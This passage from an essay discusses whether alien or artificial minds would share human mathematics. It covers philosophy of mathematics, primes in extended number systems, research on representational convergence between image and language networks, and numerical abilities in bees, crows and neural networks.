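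Forty years later, neural networks are at least a candidate. They solve hard problems without anyone building in symbols for objects or goals, though they may develop something similar in training. The principle is also very general. It implies that a mind will have goals and divide the world into objects, but not which goals or which objects, so the mind might pick out Quine's rabbit parts instead of rabbits. This hardly matters for arithmetic, because a mind that deals in separate objects of any sort has something to count.

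### What philosophies of mathematics imply about extraterrestrials

At a 1971 conference on communication with extraterrestrials, the historian William McNeill doubted that humans could make sense of an alien signal. The biologist Francis Crick replied that McNeill was forgetting mathematics, which both sides would share. Whyte reports in *Mathematical SETIbacks* that most participants agreed with Crick. Not all philosophical accounts of mathematics support Crick's view.

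Platonists hold that numbers exist independently of any mind. The mathematician Alain Connes, for example, believes in an "archaic mathematical reality" that people discover. In *Creation v Discovery* (Times Higher Education, 1995), a review of a book of Connes's conversations, the mathematician Michael Atiyah noted that if Connes is right, mathematics should be the best means of contacting extraterrestrials. But platonism implies only that extraterrestrials could find the same numbers, since they might never have a reason to look for them.

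Atiyah imagined an intelligence that would not arrive at our arithmetic, a vast and solitary jellyfish deep in the Pacific. It feels motion, temperature and pressure but never meets a separate object, so it has nothing to count. In an interview for Web of Stories, he said that people arrive at multiplication and prime numbers by counting objects and then arranging them in rectangles.

A blog post, *The mathematics of jellyfish leaves much to be desired*, replies that the jellyfish could build numbers out of nothing. The empty set could be 0, the set containing only 0 could be 1, the set containing 0 and 1 could be 2, and so on. This shows that the jellyfish *could* have numbers, but hardly that it would. Minsky's economics principle suggests a better reply. If the jellyfish ever has to solve a hard problem in limited time, it will need a plan, and it can count the plan's steps even if the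 ocean contains nothing else to count.

The set-building recipe also raises a puzzle about what numbers are. Benacerraf (1965) imagined two boys, Ernie and Johnny, who learned set theory before arithmetic. *Retour sur Benacerraf* (Rössler, 2014) quotes their different rules for getting from one number to the next. Ernie follows the jellyfish's recipe, in which the number after *x* contains *x* and all of *x*'s members. Under Johnny's rule, it contains only *x*. Ernie's 3 therefore has three members and Johnny's has one, yet the boys agree about every sum. Benacerraf concluded that numbers are not sets.

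Structuralists further conclude that arithmetic is about a pattern, not particular objects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structuralism in the Philosophy of Mathematics*, they take arithmetic to characterize "the natural number structure". On this view, an extraterrestrial whose three was a chord or a smell would share our arithmetic, as long as its three was related to its two and four as ours is. Structuralism makes arithmetic easier to share, and Dedekind's theorem shows that the pattern is definite. But structuralism, like platonism, doesn't establish whether an extraterrestrial would ever take an interest in that pattern.

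Wittgenstein's later philosophy treats mathematics as something people do. De Bruin (2001) applies it to extraterrestrials in *Wittgenstein's Philosophy of Mathematics and the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. No experience could make us call 2 × 2 = 4 false, so in one sense it is true everywhere. But Wittgenstein told his students that "you wouldn't use this calculation if things were different". He suggested that people learn multiplication as part of a method for sharing out nuts, and he imagined people who price timber by the area it covers instead of its volume. A seller could double the price of a pile of logs by spreading it over twice the ground. These people might have little use for our way of measuring volume.

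De Bruin admits that it is hard to fill in the rest of such a culture, and that Wittgenstein may have only hinted at one. The timber sellers would presumably notice that the expensive pile burned no longer than the cheap one. Whyte takes another reply from researchers who search for alien signals, which is that anyone who receives a radio message has probably built a radio telescope, and that requires a good deal of mathematics. De Bruin's conclusion is compatible with this reply, since he thinks we should expect to make contact only with beings who are quite like us.

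In *Where Mathematics Comes From*, Lakoff and Núñez (2000) argue that every belief in what they call the romance of mathematics appears to be false, including the belief that any highly intelligent beings would share our mathematics. In their account, people build mathematics with conceptual metaphors, which let them reason about one thing as if it were another. For example, we think of numbers as points on a line or as sets. They argue that these metaphors come from human bodies and brains, so the only mathematics we can know is human mathematics.

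Lakoff and Núñez deny that mathematics is arbitrary, even though their account seems to leave little hope of sharing it with a creature whose body is very different. Human minds evolved in the real world, they argue, and an extraterrestrial's would have too. Their own examples also suggest that arithmetic doesn't depend much on which metaphor people use. Someone who thinks of numbers as points and someone who thinks of them as sets both find that 2 + 2 is 4. Pogonowski (2017), in *On Conceptual Metaphors In Mathematics*, accepts that metaphors may help people form elementary notions but denies that they are the main source of new ideas in advanced mathematics.

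### Could "prime number" have meant something else?

Whyte raises a narrower objection, which would apply even if extraterrestrials resembled us in almost every way. It relies on open texture, an idea the philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced in 1945. A concept has open texture if its content leaves some possible case undecided. For example, if a neighbor's cat grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead, nothing in our past use of "cat" would determine whether it was still a cat, so we would have to decide.

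Waismann thought that mathematical concepts had no open texture, but Whyte sides with later philosophers who disagree. If "prime number" ever had open texture, another civilization could have decided the unsettled cases another way and ended up with a different concept of prime number.

Her first example is the number 1. Euclid defined a prime as a number measured "by an unit alone", which doesn't settle whether 1 is prime. Mathematicians now exclude it because of a theorem that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, apart from the order. If 1 were prime, 12 would be both 2 × 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 2 × 3, and the theorem would need an awkward exception. Whyte points out that mathematicians made this choice for elegance and convenience, and that it became universal only in the early twentieth century. Still, any mathematician who studies factors will have to treat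 1 differently from 2, 3 and 5, whether or not they call 1 prime.

A harder case arose when mathematicians extended arithmetic beyond the whole numbers. Consider the numbers *a* + *b*√−5, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers, which may be negative or zero. Adding, subtracting or multiplying two of them always gives another. In this system, 6 has two different factorizations:

6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5)

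The second factorization is correct because (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5) = 1 − (−5) = 6. We can test whether any of the four factors breaks down further by giving each number *a* + *b*√−5, where *a* and *b* are integers, the size *a*² + 5*b*². When two numbers are multiplied, their sizes multiply too. The number 2 has size 4, 3 has size 9, and 1 + √−5 and 1 − √−5 both have size 6. Only 1 and −1 have size 1, and dividing by those doesn't count as breaking a number down. So 2 could only break down into two numbers of size 2, 3 would need two factors of size 3, and each of the other two would need one factor of size 2 and one of size 3. But *a*² + 5*b*² can never equal 2 or 3, so none of the four breaks down.

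Mathematicians call such a number irreducible. They call a number prime if, whenever it divides a product, it divides at least one of the numbers multiplied. Among the ordinary whole numbers above 1, a number has either both properties or neither. The number 7 has both, while 6 has neither, since it equals 2 × 3 and divides 4 × 9 without dividing 4 or 9. In the new system, 2 is irreducible but not prime. It divides 6, which equals (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), but it divides neither factor, because halving either factor gives a number outside the system.

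Someone in 1700 who called 7 a prime number could have meant either property, and nothing in how people used the word would have shown which. Extraterrestrials could easily have kept their word for the other property. But if they ever studied these numbers, they would find, as we did, that 2 has one property and lacks the other.

Whyte imagines two planets where such differences would matter. The inhabitants of each receive the Arecibo picture and need to notice that its 1,679 digits are 23 × 73. On Twin-Prime Earth, mathematicians noticed pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, before they had a general idea of primes, and they called only those numbers prime. The number 73 qualifies because 71 is prime, but 23 doesn't, so 1,679 looks unremarkable. On the World of Pure Imagination, "prime" covers every kind of prime in every number system. Its inhabitants might note that 73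 is also (8 + 3√−1)(8 − 3√−1), and find so many other factorizations that 23 × 73 wouldn't stand out.

Whyte claims only that these histories are possible, not likely. Twin-Prime Earth seems unlikely to last. Twin primes can't replace our primes in their main use, factoring whole numbers, because 23 is not a product of twin primes. Anyone who wanted to explain how numbers factor would soon need a word for the other primes. Also, a receiver who tries every layout doesn't need primes. According to Slashdot's *Here's How We Could Begin Decoding an Alien Message Using Math*, researchers have automated that search, using image compression to measure how orderly each layout is. Vakoch told Science News that primes could then confirm the answer rather than indicate it.

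### Primes without mathematicians

In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram doubts that primes are a sign of intelligence. He argues that generating them takes only simple computations, which a vast range of systems could carry out without needing intelligence. He thinks turbulence in the gas around a star probably does more computation in a short time than humans have done in their entire history. But Whyte quotes message designers who say that no known natural process produces the sequence of primes. Both claims could be right, since Wolfram is describing what simple systems can do, not a signal anyone has received.

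If simple processes can generate primes, a list of primes is weaker evidence of a mind, but an evolving mind is also more likely to come across them, which slightly supports Minsky's argument. Wolfram's other point is more damaging to that argument, because it suggests that a mind able to pick out the primes might never do so. He sees no reason why an advanced intelligence should consider primes significant, since very little human technology depends on them and their popularity among human mathematicians proves little.

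### Where sparseness runs out

Sparseness is a very good reason to expect any intelligence to count, and nearly as good a reason to expect it to add, because adding 3 is counting on three more steps. Multiplication is repeated addition, and primes follow from multiplication. Each idea is a short step from the last, but a mind needs some reason to take that step.

The argument works much less well for axioms. We can't remove the number 4 from arithmetic, but we can change an axiom of Euclid's geometry. Euclid assumed in effect that through any point outside a line there is exactly one parallel to that line. If we assume instead that there are many, we get a geometry that is just as consistent, differs from Euclid's in more than names, and isn't unthinkably complicated. Set theory leaves a similar choice. Its standard axioms neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, which says that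 no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. Two civilizations could therefore add opposite answers to their axioms without either making a mistake.

Definitions, such as that of "prime", also leave room for choice. Lakoff and Núñez give the example of 0.999…, which equals 1 in one number system and not in another. Mathematicians have even more freedom in deciding which theorems are interesting. Arithmetic contains infinitely many truths, and they study very few of them. For example, whether the machine Antihydra stops depends on a question about odd and even numbers that nobody had asked until people analysed the machine.

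Minsky also hoped that sparseness would help explain how people come to mean the same thing by a word. He argued that if two different meanings of "green" fit the way two people use the word, one meaning is probably far more complicated than the other, so both people will have built the simpler one. This is a sensible answer to the "gavagai" and "grue" puzzles as long as the two minds find the same things simple, as people who share a brain design probably do. Minsky warned that introspection is a poor guide to what is simple, since standing on two feet feels easy only because complex machinery in the brain does the work.

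He conceded that "at some point sparseness has to fail", because complicated things can vary in so many ways. His best reply to Whyte and Wolfram is that his argument needs extraterrestrials only to count, not to share our axioms, definitions or tastes. Any two species that can count can explain the rest to each other. We could tell the mathematicians of Twin-Prime Earth in a single line which numbers we call prime, and they would agree with us about every one.

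In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to write axioms and formal proofs as whole numbers, so that checking a proof becomes a calculation. Extraterrestrials who had never thought of our geometry, or who preferred another, could therefore check our proofs using only arithmetic. But they would have gotten the concepts of our geometry from us, so we still wouldn't know whether they would have arrived at them alone.

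## Do separately trained neural networks come to represent the world alike?

Minsky's argument gives good reason to expect any intelligence to count, but it doesn't cover lemons, dogs or cars. For concepts like these, the best evidence so far comes from neural networks, because researchers can train two of them separately and compare the results. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks improve they are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality", whatever their design and whether they learn from pictures or from text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows that things cast on a wall. Photographs and captions are like those shadows, and the hypothesis is that a good enough network can work back from either to the same reality.

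In 2015 Lenc and Vedaldi took two image networks, one trained mostly on objects and the other on places. They joined the early layers of one to the later layers of the other with a simple adapter, and the combined network still worked well. Huh and colleagues later compared 78 image networks. The ones that did well on many tasks had similar representations, while the weak ones differed from the strong ones and from each other.

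"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared how image networks represent 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with how language models represent the pictures' captions. The image networks were trained only on pictures and the language models only on text, yet to some extent, pictures with similar representations had captions with similar representations. The better a language model was at predicting text, the better it matched the image networks.

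### A score for shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues measured the match with the mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each item *i*, let A(*i*) be the set of its *k* nearest neighbours in one network and B(*i*) the set of its *k* nearest neighbours in the other. With *n* items, the score is

score = (1/*n*) × the sum over all items *i* of |A(*i*) ∩ B(*i*)| / *k*

where |A(*i*) ∩ B(*i*)| is the number of neighbours that appear in both sets. A score of 1 means that every item has the same *k* neighbours in both networks, and 0 means that no item has any in common.

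Suppose each network represents an item with a single number instead of the usual hundreds or thousands. The image network arranges the items by shape, with an orange at 0, a lemon at 1, a tennis ball at 3, a racket at 8 and a frying pan at 9. The language model arranges them by how people use them, with the orange at 0, the lemon at 1, the frying pan at 4, the racket at 9 and the tennis ball at 10. With *k* = 2, each item's neighbours are as follows, nearest first.

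| Item | Neighbours in the image network | Neighbours in the language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | lemon, tennis ball | lemon, frying pan | 1 of 2 |
| Lemon | orange, tennis ball | orange, frying pan | 1 of 2 |
| Tennis ball | lemon, orange | racket, frying pan | 0 of 2 |
| Racket | frying pan, tennis ball | tennis ball, frying pan | 2 of 2 |
| Frying pan | racket, tennis ball | lemon, orange | 0 of 2 |

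The score is the average of 0.5, 0.5, 0, 1 and 0, which is 0.4.

The score of 0.4 is meaningful only relative to chance. If the two networks were unrelated, each neighbour in one would have a probability of *k*/(*n* − 1) of also being a neighbour in the other. Here that gives an expected score of 2/4, or 0.5, so the two networks did slightly worse than chance. If we count only the single nearest neighbour, two of the five items match, the orange and the lemon. The score is again 0.4, which is now better than the 1/4 expected by chance.

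In the comparison of pictures and captions, *k* was 10 and *n* was 1,024, so chance was about 0.01. The highest score was 0.16, about sixteen times chance but far below 1. At that score, an item had, on average, between one and two of its ten neighbours in common. Huh and colleagues left open whether the rest of the gap was noise or a real difference.

### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues suggested three causes:

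- **Many tasks.** Fewer representations are good for many tasks than for a few. A network that only has to tell oranges from rackets can go by colour, shape or size. If it also has to judge ripeness, recognise toys and guess weights, most of the shortcuts stop working.
- **Larger capacity.** If there is a best representation, a large network is more likely to be able to reach it than a small one.
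- **A bias to simplicity.** A large network could fit the same data in countless convoluted ways, but training tends to find simple ones, and Huh and colleagues argue that this tendency grows with size.

The appeal to simplicity resembles Minsky's sparseness principle and shares its weakness. What is simple for one kind of mind may not be simple for another, and the networks in these comparisons all learn in the same way, by small adjustments to weights. The argument from many tasks is also limited, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. A system that only predicts protein structures and one that only keeps a car in its lane may have very little in common.

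Huh and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument for an idealised world, made up of a series of events that pictures and words both record without losing anything. One common kind of training makes the similarity of two observations reflect how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. Since pictures and words record the same events, the same things occur together in both, so the similarities must match. Colour is a real case that comes close to this ideal. The researchers worked out which colours occur together in photographs and compared the result with how language models represent colour words. Both roughly matched the arrangement that people perceive.

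Real pictures and words each leave out information. No caption conveys everything about watching a total eclipse, and Huh and colleagues ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They found that more detailed captions improved the match between networks' representations of pictures and captions, as their argument predicts. But comparing pictures with captions can reveal little about concepts that are hard to photograph, such as unfairness or prime number.

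### Why big networks score higher

Stronger networks are usually bigger, and size alone can raise some similarity scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways this happens.

A wider network uses more numbers to represent each item. This can inflate measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two networks' similarities across all pairs of items at once. When each item's representation contains more numbers than there are items, random patterns match by chance, and CKA comes out well above zero even for networks that share nothing. Some of the networks that Huh and colleagues compared had eight times as many numbers per item as there were items. The neighbour score is much less vulnerable to this problem because its chance level depends on *k* and *n* but not on width.

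Each layer of a neural network has its own representation. Researchers rarely know which layers should match, so they compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons, and two 40-layer networks allow 1,600. The best of 1,600 random scores will tend to be higher than the best of 144, so networks with more layers can appear more alike by chance.

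Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects with a shuffling test:

1. Match each picture with its own caption, compare every pair of layers and write down the best score.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture gets a random one, keep the same shuffle for all layers, and write down the best score again.
3. Repeat the shuffling a few hundred times and find the threshold that only about 5 percent of the scores exceed.
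4. Subtract the threshold from the original score and divide by 1 minus the threshold. If the result is negative, count it as 0.

Suppose the original score is 0.50. If shuffled captions often score almost as well, so the threshold is 0.45, the corrected score is 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09. If the threshold is only 0.02, the corrected score is 0.48/0.98, or about 0.49.

They applied the correction to 204 pairings of an image network with a language model, using the original 1,024 pictures and captions. Before the correction, CKA scores correlated with the language model's ability at 0.86. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with size. For the neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are near each other, but not on the overall arrangement. They also found that networks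 with the same neighbours didn't place them at the same distances. They named their version of the hypothesis after Aristotle, Plato's student, and regard it as a refinement of the original.

### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

In a small collection, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very near. If only a few of 1,024 pictures show cars, those few will be the nearest neighbours of any car in both an image network and a language model, because nothing else is closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when there are many cars. The nearest neighbour in the image network might then be a car photographed from the same angle, while in the language model it might be a caption about the same make of car, so the two would differ even though both are sensible matches.

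Koepke and colleagues looked for neighbours of the same 1,024 items in a collection of 15 million. With *k* = 10, the score of one image network and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. On average, the two went from sharing more than one of each item's ten neighbours to sharing about one neighbour for every twelve items. Most of the individual matches the researchers examined in the larger collections were near-duplicates they had failed to remove, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently.

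A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance level for a collection that large, but identical representations would match at every scale. The harder test doesn't fully explain the drop, because two image networks, or two language models, scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the same large collections. The match between pictures and text also held steady as the collection grew when *k* was kept at 1 percent of its size, which in a collection of 15 million means comparing each item's 150,000 nearest neighbours. Koepke and colleagues concluded that image networks and language models both group cars together but arrange them differently within the group.

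Short captions might have explained the weaker match between image networks and language models, so the researchers tried longer ones, up to 500 words per picture. The match improved until the captions reached 100 to 250 words, then levelled off well below the match between two image networks. The researchers also used photographs that people had already sorted into categories. When they averaged each category into a single point, the arrangement of the categories was quite similar in image networks and language models, with a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of image networks.

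Image networks and language models do seem to share some detail within categories, as well as the coarse categories themselves, even if their ten nearest neighbours out of millions are rarely the same. Among pictures of the same kind of thing, the match between image networks and language models was 77 to 85 percent as good as the match between one image network and another.

Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including recent ones, to see whether stronger models still match image networks better. The trend partly continued when they measured strength by text prediction or common sense. When they measured it by reasoning and general knowledge, the match had stopped improving among the newest models, so it is risky to assume that stronger future networks will close the gap.

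### Relations without distances

Gröger and colleagues had compared a local measure of which items are related with global measures that depend on how far apart the items are. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that these measures differ both in whether they are local or global and in whether they depend on distance. To separate the two differences, they needed a global measure that ignored distance.

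For each network, they built a tree that links all the items with the smallest possible total length. The score is the share of links that appear in both trees. In the example with the orange and the racket, the image network's tree links the items in the order orange, lemon, tennis ball, racket, frying pan. The language model's tree links them in the order orange, lemon, frying pan, racket, tennis ball. Three of the four links are the same, but their lengths can differ. The tennis ball and racket are 5 apart in the image network and 1 apart in the language model, while the racket and frying pan are 1 apart in the image network and 5 apart in the language model.

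Using the same 204 pairings and shuffling test as Gröger and colleagues, You and colleagues found that every pairing did better than chance on both neighbours and trees. Pairings that scored high on one also scored high on the other. So the agreement on relations wasn't only local.

They then gave less credit for a shared neighbour or link if the two networks disagreed about the distance. When a 10 percent disagreement removed about 60 percent of the credit, the neighbour score fell to 39 percent of its original value and the tree score to 35 percent. When a 1 percent disagreement removed about as much, they fell to 5.8 and 5.5 percent. A test that strict would lower almost any score, so these numbers don't mean much by themselves. The more telling result is that larger networks lost most of their advantage over smaller ones as the test got stricter.

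All three groups found that image networks and language models match much better than chance on which things belong together. Gröger's group and You's group also agree that the networks don't match on exact distances, even for items that are close neighbours in both. But Gröger's group limits the convergence to neighbourhoods, while You's group extends it to the whole collection.

Koepke et al. disagree with Gröger about what counts as a neighbourhood. They consider ten neighbours out of 1,024, about 1 percent of the collection, coarse, and in their experiment agreement collapsed on much smaller neighbourhoods. You et al. also used the 1,024 items, so their tree may mostly reflect the same broad categories. The evidence is therefore stronger for a shared rough map of what goes with what than for a shared model of reality.

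### What might make networks match

The pattern may arise because networks represent things as combinations of attributes, such as yellow, sour and fruit for a lemon. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, show mathematically that if two networks use the same attributes but weight them differently, things that share many attributes can be neighbours in both networks even though the distances between them differ. They also rewrote each representation as a combination of a few features. These simplified representations of pictures and text often matched each other better than the originals did.

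The training task matters too. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) argues that predicting the next word is an inefficient way to learn what pictures and text have in common. The start of a document and its continuation share an author's wording and style, so part of a language model's representation encodes these features, which no picture shows. Balestriero and LeCun instead trained text networks to give similar representations to different descriptions of the same picture.

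They proved that in an idealised world, networks trained in this way on pictures and on text would learn the same representation apart from a rotation, and so would match on distances as well as neighbours. In practice, their text network with 109 million weights scored 0.184 on the original 1,024 items, while a language model with 72 billion weights scored 0.154. Even the higher score is far below 1, and it was measured on the small collection. Two of the three training texts for each picture came from a captioning program that had processed the picture, so a vision system had already selected what those texts described.

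Balestriero and LeCun's result is encouraging for independent convergence in one respect. Their theorem requires each learner to know which observations are of the same scene, and a creature could learn this without captions, for example by walking around a rock and seeing it from many sides. When they trained image networks on different frames of the same video clip, instead of different crops of one frame, the networks matched text slightly better.

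### Translating without a dictionary

The strongest evidence that networks share detailed structure comes from translating one network's representations into another's. A text-embedding model turns each passage into a vector and gives similar vectors to passages with similar meanings. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a program that learns to translate one such model's vectors into another's without seeing any passage encoded by both models.

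Vec2vec was trained on a million vectors from each model, made from different passages. The training had three main requirements. Another network, trained to spot fakes, should be unable to tell a translated vector from a genuine one. A vector translated there and back should end up close to where it started. Vectors that were close together before translation should still be close together afterwards.

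To test vec2vec, Jha and colleagues used it to translate one model's vector for a new passage, then looked for the closest match among 8,192 genuine vectors from another model. The closest match was the right passage 82 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the pair of models. Some of the models shared a design and were easy to match anyway, but vec2vec also did well on models with different designs, for which simpler methods did no better than guessing.

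This is like lining up two unlabeled star charts using only the patterns of the stars. It works only if both charts show much the same patterns, in enough detail to rule out other alignments. Lederberg's idea of sending extraterrestrials a whole book in English relied on the same principle.

But these models had far more in common than people and extraterrestrials would. The vectors all came from passages in one collection of search questions and Wikipedia answers, and the models had all learned from human text. Jha and colleagues limit their hypothesis to networks with the same training objective and the same kind of data. When they tried the translator on medical records, it found the right match between models with different designs only 1 to 60 percent of the time. Translation to and from CLIP, a model trained partly on pictures, succeeded 0 to 72 percent of the time. The method also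 needed tens of thousands of vectors, and its training was so unstable that the researchers had to pick the best of several attempts.

Researchers have had some success with less similar networks. Balestriero and LeCun matched an image network to a text network without paired examples, and for 64 percent of pictures the right category was among the top five out of 100. This fits Koepke's conclusion, since the matching requires only that both networks arrange broad categories alike. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) also describes translation without paired examples, but between members of the same species. It uses vectors learned from scans of people's brains as they looked at photographs.

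### Shared information that does not drive answers

Two networks may contain the same information but use it differently, or not use it at all. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) looked for such cases in 16 language models working on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions.

Usama and Chang trained a probe to predict, from one model's activity, whether that model would answer correctly. They then applied the same probe to other models. It was right 66 percent of the time, so the models seemed to share some information about correctness. But this information had little effect on the models' answers. When they removed it from a model's activity, only 1.5 percent of the answers changed, or 5.5 percent in a test with more problems.

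The probe's success was modest, since always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9 percent of the time, so there may not have been much shared information to remove. The method also removes only information that a linear probe can find, and the models might have used shared information encoded in a more complicated way.

Usama and Chang's other comparisons support the same conclusion. Using CKA, they found that models were very similar in the layers before the answer formed (0.875) but much less similar afterwards (0.274). Models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong than on problems that most got right, which is odd if models become alike by getting closer to the truth. Only in mathematics were they more alike on the problems they solved, perhaps because there are few correct ways to do a calculation.

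Usama and Chang also compared the networks before training, when their weights were still random. The untrained networks scored 0.864, while the trained ones scored 0.612. They didn't apply Gröger's correction, so both scores are probably inflated, but width can't explain the difference because each network is equally wide before and after training. Much of the similarity must come from the design that human engineers gave the networks, which makes it inherited similarity even though no training data was involved.

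### What are the shared representations about?

Similarity scores reflect only correlations, which don't determine what a state stands for. Even a perfect match between networks would therefore leave Fodor's problem of what a state stands for when it responds both to dogs and to badly lit horses. Landau and Keren conclude that the evidence for the Platonic hypothesis also fits a weaker one, that networks trained on large amounts of data develop similar useful structures. The evidence doesn't show that these networks represent a single underlying reality.

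The philosopher Ruth Millikan holds that what a state is about depends on its function, which comes from its history. On her view, a state in a frog's brain is about flies if frogs evolved to use it for catching flies. Donald Davidson imagined a difficult case for such theories, in which lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally creates an exact copy of a living man. The copy has no history, so on Millikan's view his thoughts are about nothing.

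Landau and Keren prefer Nicholas Shea's version, in which the swamp man's states come to be about things once he starts learning from success and failure. A neural network also learns from success and failure in training, so on this view its states can be about something even though it has no evolutionary history. What they are about depends partly on how the rest of the network uses them, and the neighbour score doesn't measure that use.

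*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks trained on different kinds of data have similar structure, but argues that their representations can't converge on the statistical model of reality that Huh and colleagues describe, because that model isn't a representation. This objection seems easier to answer, because two maps of a coastline can become more alike as both become more accurate, even though the coastline isn't a map.

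The weaker hypothesis is still useful for working out which concepts a nonhuman mind would share, provided the learners being compared are different enough. If very different learners developed similar useful structures, they would probably sort many things in the same way, whether or not their states were about the same reality.

### The human source of the data

Most of these networks learned from pictures and text that people made, so they are fairly similar in the respect that matters here. Photographers choose what to photograph and place it in the middle of the frame, and caption writers choose what to mention. An image network and a language model may both represent lemons and oranges as similar because the fruits themselves are similar, or because people photograph them in the same bowl and write about them in the same recipes.

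Bangachev and colleagues compared language models with text-embedding models and found that their representations matched better for common English words than for rare ones. They explain this by sample size, since a network represents a word more accurately when it appears more often in the training text. But how often a word appears depends on what people like to write about, so two networks might match well on "handbag" and badly on a mineral that covers half of another planet.

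Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers often choose designs to make AI systems think as humans do, and that everyone favours designs that run well on the available computer chips. These preferences could make networks more alike, and more like us, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

A better test would use networks with different designs, trained on data that people had not selected. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) partly did this in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*. They trained networks to predict what happens next in simple simulations, such as pushing a block or moving a rope. The networks used different image encoders, which other researchers had already trained on existing pictures. Networks whose encoders were transformers, the design behind most current language models, generally became more alike as they learned to predict. The network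 with an older type of encoder, ResNet, did not. It was also the worst at most of the tasks, so it may have differed because of its design or because it had learned less about the simulated world.

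## Do animals and machines handle numbers and proofs as we do?

Networks trained on human photographs and captions can't show what a mind would work out without us. Animals are a better test in that respect because they don't learn from human writing. Minsky's sparseness principle also gives a stronger reason to expect agreement on number than on any other concept.

In 2018 Scarlett Howard and colleagues trained honeybees to choose whichever of two cards showed fewer shapes, from one to four, by rewarding right choices with sugar water and punishing wrong ones with bitter quinine. The researchers then offered a blank card beside a card with shapes. The bees had never earned sugar from a blank card, but they chose it more often than chance would predict, which suggests that they treated it as the low end of the same scale. They were better at telling a blank card from one with six shapes than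 from one with a single shape.

The next year the same group tested 14 bees on arithmetic. Each bee flew into a maze past a card with a few shapes on it. The reward was behind a card with one more shape if the shapes were blue, or one fewer if they were yellow. After 100 training trials, the bees chose correctly 63 to 72 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

### Dots, area and edges

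The usual objection to such experiments is that the animals may be tracking something that varies with number, rather than number itself. Four dots cover more of a card than one dot of the same size. Experimenters can shrink the dots to keep the total area equal, but the combined length of the dots' edges then grows with the square root of their number, so four small dots have twice as much edge as one big dot. If the experimenters equalise the edges instead, the four dots cover only a quarter as much area as the single dot. They can vary these cues from card to card so that no single cue is always reliable, but they can't remove them all at once.

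In 2021 HaDi MaBouDi and colleagues found evidence for this objection. They trained bees on cards of the usual kind, and the bees did well. But further tests, which set number against the other cues, showed that the bees had learned the other cues. The researchers also built a simple model of bee vision that did no numerical processing, and it reproduced several results that others had taken as signs of counting. They suggested that a sense of magnitude may be more basic than a sense of number. This doesn't prove that Howard's bees also relied on other cues, but it makes the bee evidence much weaker than it looks. What MaBouDi's bees learned is also a real case of the "grue" problem, in which a substitute fits all the familiar examples.

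Crows have individual brain cells that each respond most strongly to one number. Helen Ditz and Andreas Nieder (2015) recorded these cells with electrodes while showing crows a group of one to five dots and then, after a pause, a second group. The crows had to respond if both groups had the same number of dots, while the size and arrangement of the dots varied. A cell that responded most to three dots fired less for two and four, and even less for one and five. Nieder's group later found such cells in crows that had only learned to tell colours apart, so training with numbers hadn't created them.

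In 2024 Diana Liao, Nieder and colleagues used caws instead of dots, which removed area and density as cues. They taught three crows to caw one, two, three or four times, depending on which sign or sound they were given, and then to peck a key to show that they had finished. Most mistakes were off by one. The crows might still have tracked how long they had been calling rather than the number of caws, but the sound of the first caw already predicted how many would follow, so they seem to have planned the number in advance.

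Monkeys have similar number cells, in a part of the brain that birds lack. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived over 300 million years ago, so the two lines may have evolved this way of handling number separately. But both started with the same kind of nerve cell and had many of the same uses for number, such as choosing the bush with more berries.

### Number detectors in networks that never learned to count

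Khaled Nasr, Pooja Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) showed patterns of 1 to 30 dots to an artificial neural network that had learned to sort photographs into a thousand categories, such as breeds of dog. Nearly a tenth of the units in one of its later layers each responded most strongly to a particular number of dots, regardless of their size or spacing. As in crows and monkeys, units tuned to larger numbers were less precise.

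The training photographs came from people, but that may not matter here. In 2021 Gwangsu Kim and colleagues found number-tuned units in an image network that had had no training at all, only random weights. In such a network some units happen to respond more as dots are added and others happen to respond less. A later unit that adds up a few of each can easily end up with a peak in the middle. A rough sensitivity to number therefore seems to cost almost nothing, at least in a system with this layout. (Human engineers chose the layout, partly by imitating the visual system of mammals.)

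The number sense of these animals and networks supports Minsky's claim that number comes early and often, but it isn't arithmetic. How well they tell two numbers apart depends on the ratio between them, so they distinguish 5 from 10 about as well as 10 from 20, and can't reliably tell 23 from 24. A mind limited in this way could never find out that 23 is prime and 24 is not. It also lacks the idea that every number has exactly one next number, which Dedekind needed for his proof that all versions of arithmetic have the same structure.

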